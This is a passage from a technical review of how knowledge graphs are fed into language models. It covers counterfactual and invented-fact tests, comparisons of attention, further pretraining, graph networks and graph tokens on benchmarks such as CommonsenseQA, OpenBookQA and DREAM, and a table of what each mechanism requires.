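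Invented facts can separate the explanations, because pretraining can't contain them. Suppose a graph names the director of a film that doesn't exist. Four tests then have different meanings:

| Facts in the question | Facts supplied | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Real | None | The model knows the facts, or the question gives the answer away |
| Invented | None | The question gives the answer away |
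| Invented | The right ones | The facts reach the answer, if the score is low without them |
| Invented | From another question | Something other than the right facts produces the answer |

A low score in the third test means that the model can't use the facts supplied, however well it does on real ones.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two versions of the same tasks, one with real names and one with invented names, and subtracts the second score from the first to measure how much memory helps. Suppose a model scores 60 and 10 without any documents, so memory adds 50 points. If documents raise the scores to 80 and 75, the gap shrinks to 5, so the documents supply most of what the model needs. If they raise the scores only to 80 and 30, the gap is still 50, so the model still depends mostly on memory.

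The test must also use facts the module was not trained on. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) describes an injector for a frozen model that reached 100% accuracy on its training facts and 0% on held-out facts. KBLaM passed this test with its held-out invented triples.

Another test alters real facts. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that language models often fall back on what they learned in training when a question asks them to reason from a changed fact. A model that still answers that Obama was born in Hawaii may have received the altered triple but answered from its training instead. *From Style to Facts* (2025) reduces such conflicts by inventing facts about entities with very short Wikipedia articles, and *MemoReason* (2026) replaces names with ones that resemble no well-known entity.

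Everyday knowledge is harder to test with invented names, because a question about a made-up object gives the model little to reason about. Invented names also wouldn't detect a system that only counts edges, like the Graph Soft Counter. To detect one, a test must give the wrong options as many edges of each type as the right one.

Another approach keeps real facts but looks separately at questions that the model gets wrong without them. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) does this with prompts of 50 triples. Replacing triples off the path to the answer with triples from an unrelated question made no difference, even on those questions. Removing the path caused a large loss. The models therefore used the facts, and most of the damage had no effect only because it left the triples they needed intact. A test that scrambles a random part of a graph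 can easily miss this dependence.

### Proposed remedies

Fu and colleagues blame the size and complexity of the knowledge source. In a test with triples written out as text, using more triples per entity generally narrowed the gap between right and random knowledge. They therefore replaced Wikidata's triples with a short description, such as "Grumpy Cat cat animal", based on WordNet's much smaller set of concepts.

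On FewRel, the model scored 87.34 with the right descriptions and 83.43 with random ones, a much wider gap than ERNIE's. But plain BERT scored 84.89, so more than a third of the gap comes from the harm done by random descriptions. On TACRED, which also tests relations, the gap was 5.5 points, but the scores with random descriptions had a standard deviation of 8.8 between training runs. On Open Entity, the gap was only 0.4. Fu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT, which answered 46 of 50 questions correctly with the descriptions and 44 without them, but 50 questions are too few to show that the descriptions helped.

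*TokenMem* (2026) changes the training instead. It trains its cross-attention first on ordinary questions with supporting facts, then on counterfactual ones. A model that has already learned that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner* can answer correctly without the triple, so the ordinary question does little to train it to use the triple. If the triple names someone else and training rewards that name, the model has to use the triple to answer correctly.

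However, a model trained to follow false facts will probably also follow grounding errors. In the medical systems that Zeng and colleagues examined, such a model might base its answer on serine and ethanol whenever the linker found nothing. The training therefore also needs examples with irrelevant facts, so that the model learns to ignore them.

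## Direct comparisons of the mechanisms

Tests with wrong facts examine one module at a time. Ranking attention, key-value memories, scoring functions and graph convolutions would require running all four with the same language model, questions and retrieved facts. Each existing experiment does only part of this. The advice to use attention with models like BERT comes from one of the oldest experiments, by Ma and colleagues.

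### Attention and further pretraining

Ma and colleagues tested two ways of adding knowledge to a system that combined BERT with an option comparison network, whose layers give each answer option information about the others before scoring it. In the first, an injection cell attended to the triples retrieved for each question. In the second, they further pretrained BERT to fill in hidden words in sentences of everyday knowledge before fine-tuning it on questions.

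For ConceptNet, Ma and colleagues pretrained on 930,000 English sentences from Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), the volunteer project behind much of ConceptNet. They had first tried ConceptNet triples written as pseudo-sentences, but these brought little gain. For ATOMIC, they turned the triples into sentences and masked only words from the object.

They tested the system on CommonsenseQA and on DREAM, a set of 10,197 questions about dialogues from exams for learners of English. Each DREAM question has three options, and about a third require everyday knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development questions and the DREAM test questions, averaged over three training runs.

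| Version | CommonsenseQA | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| No added knowledge | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| Attention over ConceptNet | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| Attention over ATOMIC | – | 70.1 |
| Pretraining on OMCS | 65.2 | 62.6 |
| Pretraining on ATOMIC | 61.2 | 58.8 |
| Pretraining on OMCS, attention over ConceptNet | 69.0 | – |

On CommonsenseQA, attention added 3.2 points (2.8 in the paper's text, but the scores in its table differ by 3.2), and pretraining on OMCS added 1.1. Attention added another 3.8 points to the model pretrained on OMCS, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

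On DREAM, attention changed the score by at most 0.3 points, while further pretraining lowered it by 7.2 points with OMCS and 11.0 with ATOMIC. The experiment's best-supported finding is that attention harmed performance much less than further pretraining when the knowledge fitted the questions poorly. Ma and colleagues explain that further pretraining shifts all of BERT's weights towards the subject matter of the knowledge source.

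Sentence length may also have contributed. The pretraining sentences had at most 35 tokens for OMCS and 45 for ATOMIC, whereas a DREAM dialogue with its question can have 512. Three passes through short sentences may have made BERT worse at connecting distant parts of a long text, regardless of what the sentences said. CommonsenseQA inputs have at most 60 tokens, which would explain why OMCS pretraining did no harm there. Pretraining on equally short sentences without everyday knowledge would distinguish between the two explanations.

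Attention's lead over pretraining on CommonsenseQA is less certain than the DREAM result. Ma and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs, and they quote a leaderboard entry that reached 68.8 with BERT and OMCS pretraining but no retrieved triples, 3.6 points above their own OMCS pretraining and 1.5 above attention. Which method scores higher may therefore depend on how well the pretraining is done.

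### Results by question type

Ma and colleagues also grouped the CommonsenseQA questions by the ConceptNet relation between the concept in the question and the right answer. The table leaves out rare relations.

| Relation (number of questions) | No added knowledge | Attention, ConceptNet | Pretraining, OMCS | Pretraining, ATOMIC | OMCS and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtLocation (596) | 64.9 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 62.8 | 71.6 |
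| Causes (194) | 66.5 | 70.6 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 71.6 |
| CapableOf (109) | 65.1 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| Antonym (92) | 55.4 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 | 59.8 |
| HasPrerequisite (46) | 69.6 | 73.9 | 71.7 | 63.0 | 69.6 |
| HasSubevent (39) | 64.1 | 66.7 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 69.2 |
| CausesDesire (28) | 57.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 75.0 |
| Desires (27) | 66.7 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 70.4 |

Attention improved results on all eight question types. On AtLocation, which accounts for about half of the questions, OMCS pretraining did better than attention. Most of attention's overall lead over OMCS pretraining comes from Causes, where attention answered 13 more questions correctly.

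The bottom rows of the table contain too few questions to support conclusions. Attention's largest gain, 11.1 points on Desires, amounts to three questions. Ma and colleagues argue that ATOMIC pretraining helped on Desires and CausesDesire because ATOMIC has similar relations, but those gains amount to two questions and one question, respectively. Every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, so the breakdown probably comes from a single training run.

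About 500 of DREAM's test questions are labelled by the kind of reasoning they require. OMCS pretraining lowered accuracy most on the 54 matching questions, which mainly require finding the statement in the dialogue that fits an option. It led to ten fewer correct answers on these questions, and ATOMIC pretraining led to twelve fewer, although they hardly call for outside knowledge. ATOMIC pretraining lowered accuracy even more on the 14 questions labelled only as requiring everyday knowledge, but that drop was just four questions.

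Attention over ATOMIC raised the number of correct answers by ten on the 196 questions labelled as requiring everyday knowledge. This is plausible because many DREAM questions are about what somebody feels or thinks, and ATOMIC covers such reactions. Attention over ConceptNet raised the number by only three, improving results in one of the three groups of everyday-knowledge questions and slightly lowering them in the other two. Even the ATOMIC result is hard to trust, since accuracy on the full test set rose by only 0.3 points.

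### The advantage of testing ConceptNet on its own questions

Ma and colleagues point out that their search recovers the part of ConceptNet that CommonsenseQA's creators used to build each question. This gives any method that uses ConceptNet an advantage it wouldn't have on other questions. For example, a missing triple can reveal which option the crowd workers made up.

A rough calculation suggests that this could add 2.2 points to accuracy, more than two thirds of the gain from attention. Without added knowledge, the system got 35.9% of the questions wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options, it chose the made-up one in about 9% of all questions. If the made-up option never had a triple and the system learned to rule it out, guessing among the other four options would correct a quarter of that 9%. The real effect is probably smaller, because made-up options often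 have triples, as all five options do in the revolving-door question.

Ma and colleagues didn't test the cell with triples from other questions, so it's unclear how much of the 3.2-point gain depends on the content of the facts. ConceptNet produced no gain on DREAM, which wasn't built from it.

The experiment also doesn't show how attention compares with key-value memories, scoring functions or graph convolutions, which appear only in the paper's literature review. Zhong and colleagues did compare two of these mechanisms and found that a key-value memory did worse than their own scoring function, but they didn't describe how they had set up the memory.

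The recommendation became harder to check as later chapters repeated it. Oltramari and colleagues included it in their 2020 chapter, along with the claim that attention doesn't lower performance even when the knowledge fits the questions poorly. That claim rests on DREAM, but the chapter gives only the CommonsenseQA results, where attention used ConceptNet, the source that fits best. The 2022 chapter by Oltramari and colleagues reprints the same table and claim, then raises the concern that language models may overfit to particular datasets without learning to use everyday knowledge elsewhere.

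### Graph modules on one base model

Zhang and colleagues compared GreaseLM with older graph modules attached to the same language model. For OpenBookQA, the language model was AristoRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that receives relevant science facts as text, so the scores measure what ConceptNet adds to those facts. For CommonsenseQA, it was ordinary RoBERTa, and the table also gives the variation between training runs.

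| Module | How it processes the graph | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4 | 68.7 ± 0.6 |
| GconAttn | Attention matches concepts in the question with concepts in the option | 71.8 | 68.6 ± 1.0 |
| R-GCN | Messages follow the edges, with a matrix for each relation | 74.6 | 68.4 ± 0.7 |
| Relation Network | A small network reads each pair of linked concepts separately | 75.4 | 69.1 ± 0.2 |
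| MHGRN | Messages follow paths of several edges | 80.6 | 71.1 ± 0.8 |
| QA-GNN | Messages also pass through a node for the question | 82.8 | 73.4 ± 0.9 |
| GreaseLM | Text and graph exchange information at five layers | 84.8 | 74.2 ± 0.4 |

Three of the six graph modules made AristoRoBERTa worse, by 3.0 to 6.6 points, and the other three improved it by 2.2 to 6.4 points.

The type of mechanism is a poor predictor of a model's OpenBookQA score. R-GCN, MHGRN, QA-GNN and GreaseLM all pass messages between neighbouring nodes, yet their scores span 10.2 points. GconAttn uses attention, the Relation Network processes pairs separately and R-GCN passes messages, but their scores are within 3.6 points of one another.

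One likely reason is that the better modules make more use of the question when they process the graph, as QA-GNN's ablation suggested. Module size may also matter, because OpenBookQA has only 5,957 questions, including those for testing, which is little data for training many new weights. Graph Soft Counter, a tiny scoring function derived from graph networks, outperformed every module in the table when used with the same kind of base model. QA-GNN also uses attention to weight its messages, so the four categories overlap in practice.

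The ranking of the top models is less certain than the overall spread in scores. GreaseLM's lead over QA-GNN on OpenBookQA is ten of 500 test questions, and Zhang and colleagues don't report variation between runs for this benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, the two models performed about equally on questions without a prepositional phrase, and GreaseLM did better on questions with one. Zhang and colleagues use these phrases as a measure of how many conditions a question contains, and take the result as support for exchanging information at several layers.

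The differences are very small on medical exam questions. SapBERT, a biomedical language model, answered 37.2% correctly without a graph, 38.0% with QA-GNN and 38.5% with GreaseLM. Poor grounding may explain this, since more than half of the benchmark's answer options had no linked concept in the data released with QA-GNN.

A larger language model could also replace the graph. UnifiedQA, a text model with 11 billion weights, scored 87.2% on OpenBookQA, 2.4 points above GreaseLM, which is about a thirtieth of its size. The comparison of modules is therefore informative for small encoders, but it gives little reason to expect the same ranking in current models.

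### Text, embeddings and merged models

For large language models, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from May, compare three ways to supply a graph. Developers can write it out as text, compress it into vectors with a graph network, or merge the graph network with the transformer's own layers. The paper contains no new experiments, but it gives three considerations for choosing:

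- Text usually needs no training and works with closed models. Embeddings require a trained graph encoder and sometimes fine-tuning of the language model. Merged models need extensive pretraining, which Wang and colleagues know of only for models with fewer than 10 billion weights.
- Text often works best when the structure is simple and the nodes have informative names, as in questions about small knowledge graphs. Embeddings and merged models do better when the structure matters most, for instance in predicting the properties of molecules.
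- Written-out graphs take up the most space, because every node or edge may need a sentence. Merged models typically use one token per node and can handle hundreds of nodes. An encoder can compress thousands of nodes into a single vector.

The vector is compact, but the language model may not be able to use what it contains, as G-Retriever's nearly identical tokens showed. Retrieval also reduces the need for compression, since subgraphs as small as G-Retriever's take up little space in a current model's input.

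Much of the time is spent building the graph and selecting from it before the facts reach the model, and changing the injection mechanism doesn't shorten these steps. Wang and colleagues cite a system that took 281 minutes to build a graph from a million tokens of text with GPT-4, and methods that can take more than 600 seconds to select a subgraph from a dense graph.

Wang and colleagues call the lack of a standard benchmark a major gap. Papers on graph injection use different language models, training data, tasks and measures, so their scores can rarely be compared.

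### Newer tests with a shared model

A month later, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap with *GraphInfer-Bench*. They tested seven graph-token systems with the same language model, text encoder and type of graph network. They also fine-tuned Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, on the same graphs written as text, and gave the text to Claude Opus 4.7 without fine-tuning it. They used GraphSAGE, a graph network without a language model, as a reference.

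The graphs link papers, patents, products, encyclopedia articles or physics questions. Each graph has only one type of edge, such as "cites", so the benchmark doesn't test how well a model uses fact triples. Each answer requires looking at several nodes together. The table gives averages over six graphs, with 300 test questions for each task on each graph. Every row except the last shows accuracy in per cent. The last row measures agreement with the correct grouping, where 100 is perfect.

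| Task | Seven graph-token systems | Llama 3, text | Claude, text | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the topic of a node with a hidden title | 11.5–53.9 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 60.5 |
| Judge the relation between two nodes | 49.5–78.3 | 82.1 | 99.2 | 72.3 |
| Name the theme of a cluster | 12.5–80.0 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 88.5 |
| Find the node that doesn't belong | 6.6–10.2 | 39.0 | 64.2 | 41.2 |
| Sort nodes into groups | 2.6–6.6 | 27.6 | 31.1 | 45.7 |

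Text beat the best graph-token system on four of the five tasks. The gap was largest when the model had to compare individual nodes. As on OpenBookQA, scores varied widely among systems that use the same mechanism, with graph-token systems scoring from 12.5% to 80.0% at naming a theme.

The training target also mattered. Peng and colleagues normally trained the models to write reasons with each answer. When they left the reasons out of training, the accuracy of three graph-token systems at naming hidden topics and themes fell by tens of points. The models trained on text did not show a similar drop.

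Peng and colleagues then placed each node's title next to its graph token. On patents, the titles of direct neighbours raised one system, LLaGA, from a score of 4.7% to 88.3% at naming themes. On research papers, LLaGA found the odd node in 10.4% of cases with tokens alone, 14.3% with the titles of direct neighbours, and 56.3% when it also had the titles of the neighbours' neighbours.

With all these titles, LLaGA also did better than Llama 3 with text alone on three of the five tasks for papers and on four for patents. On papers, for example, it named 93.0% of the themes correctly, while Llama 3 named 71.3%. This is some of the better evidence that graph tokens can add something to text, but the prompts had different layouts, and the extra weights may have helped. Keeping the titles and swapping in tokens from another graph would show whether the model uses what the tokens contain.

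Results from two other papers also favour vectors over text. *LLM4Impact* (2026) predicts the impact of research papers from their text and their place in a citation network. With the language model frozen, vectors from a graph network consistently did better than a written description of the same structure. This fits the view of Wang and colleagues that embeddings suit tasks where structure matters, since a paper's place in a network is hard to put into words. But the vectors come with a trained projector, and the learned constant in G-Retriever showed how much such a projector can contribute without any graph.

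*Beyond Textual Context* (2025) reports that giving a model retrieved knowledge-graph facts as plain text led to worse answers than no retrieval, with or without fine-tuning. The paper's system, which also encodes the graph's structure, did better than text alone. Adding facts as text can evidently make answers worse, particularly when retrieval returns irrelevant triples.

Duggal and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison for questions that need several facts, because they use the same frozen model and retrieved passages throughout. Neither graph paths written as text nor a graph bias on attention raised the F1 score, and most of the gain from cross-attention remained when the concepts came from other questions.

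Combining text-similarity search with a search through the graph raised F1 by 0.024, three times the 0.008 gained by supplying the right concepts in cross-attention. The model scored 0.145 without passages, 0.164 with passages found by text similarity alone, and 0.188 with the combined search. The gain from the combined search is hard to explain, because it found slightly fewer of the supporting passages (66.2% instead of 68.7%). The graph search recovered a missed passage for only 6 of the 200 questions and brought in at least one additional irrelevant passage for 170.

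### What each mechanism requires

None of these comparisons includes all four mechanisms, so the choice may depend on practical requirements. Many commercial models accept only text, which rules out every method that changes hidden states or adds vectors to the input. With open models, developers can often leave the original weights frozen. For example, *Beyond Prefixes* trains only small LoRA matrices in its added cross-attention. Graph tokens also work with frozen models, but Di Francesco and colleagues mention earlier work in which some ways of producing several tokens were unstable until the developers also trained the language model with LoRA.

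Methods that retrieve triples for each question can use an edited graph immediately, but the answer may not change if the language model learned the old fact in pretraining, as happened with the edited memory of Verga and colleagues. The table includes further pretraining for comparison.

| Mechanism | Where the facts enter | What developers train | Access to the language model's weights | How to update a fact |
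|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention above the last layer | Between the language model and the answer layers | The added cell and the answer layers, often the language model too | Needed | Edit the triple |
| Gated cross-attention | Between the language model's layers | The added attention and its gate | Needed | Edit the triple and encode it again |
| Key-value memory | In the attention layers or after the last layer | The matrices for queries, keys and values, or the whole model | Needed | Replace the stored key or value |
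| Scoring function | At the output | The scorer and the weight of its rating | Not needed if the model provides answer scores or several candidates | Edit the triple, and retrain the scorer if its vectors contain the fact |
| Graph convolution | At the answer layer or in the upper layers | The graph network, usually the language model too | Needed | Edit the triple and run the graph network again |
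| Graph token | In the input, as a vector | The graph network and projector, sometimes LoRA matrices | Needed | Edit the triple and compute a new token |
| Verbalised graph | In the input, as words | Nothing | Not needed | Edit the text |
| Further pretraining | In the weights | The whole language model | Needed | Train again |
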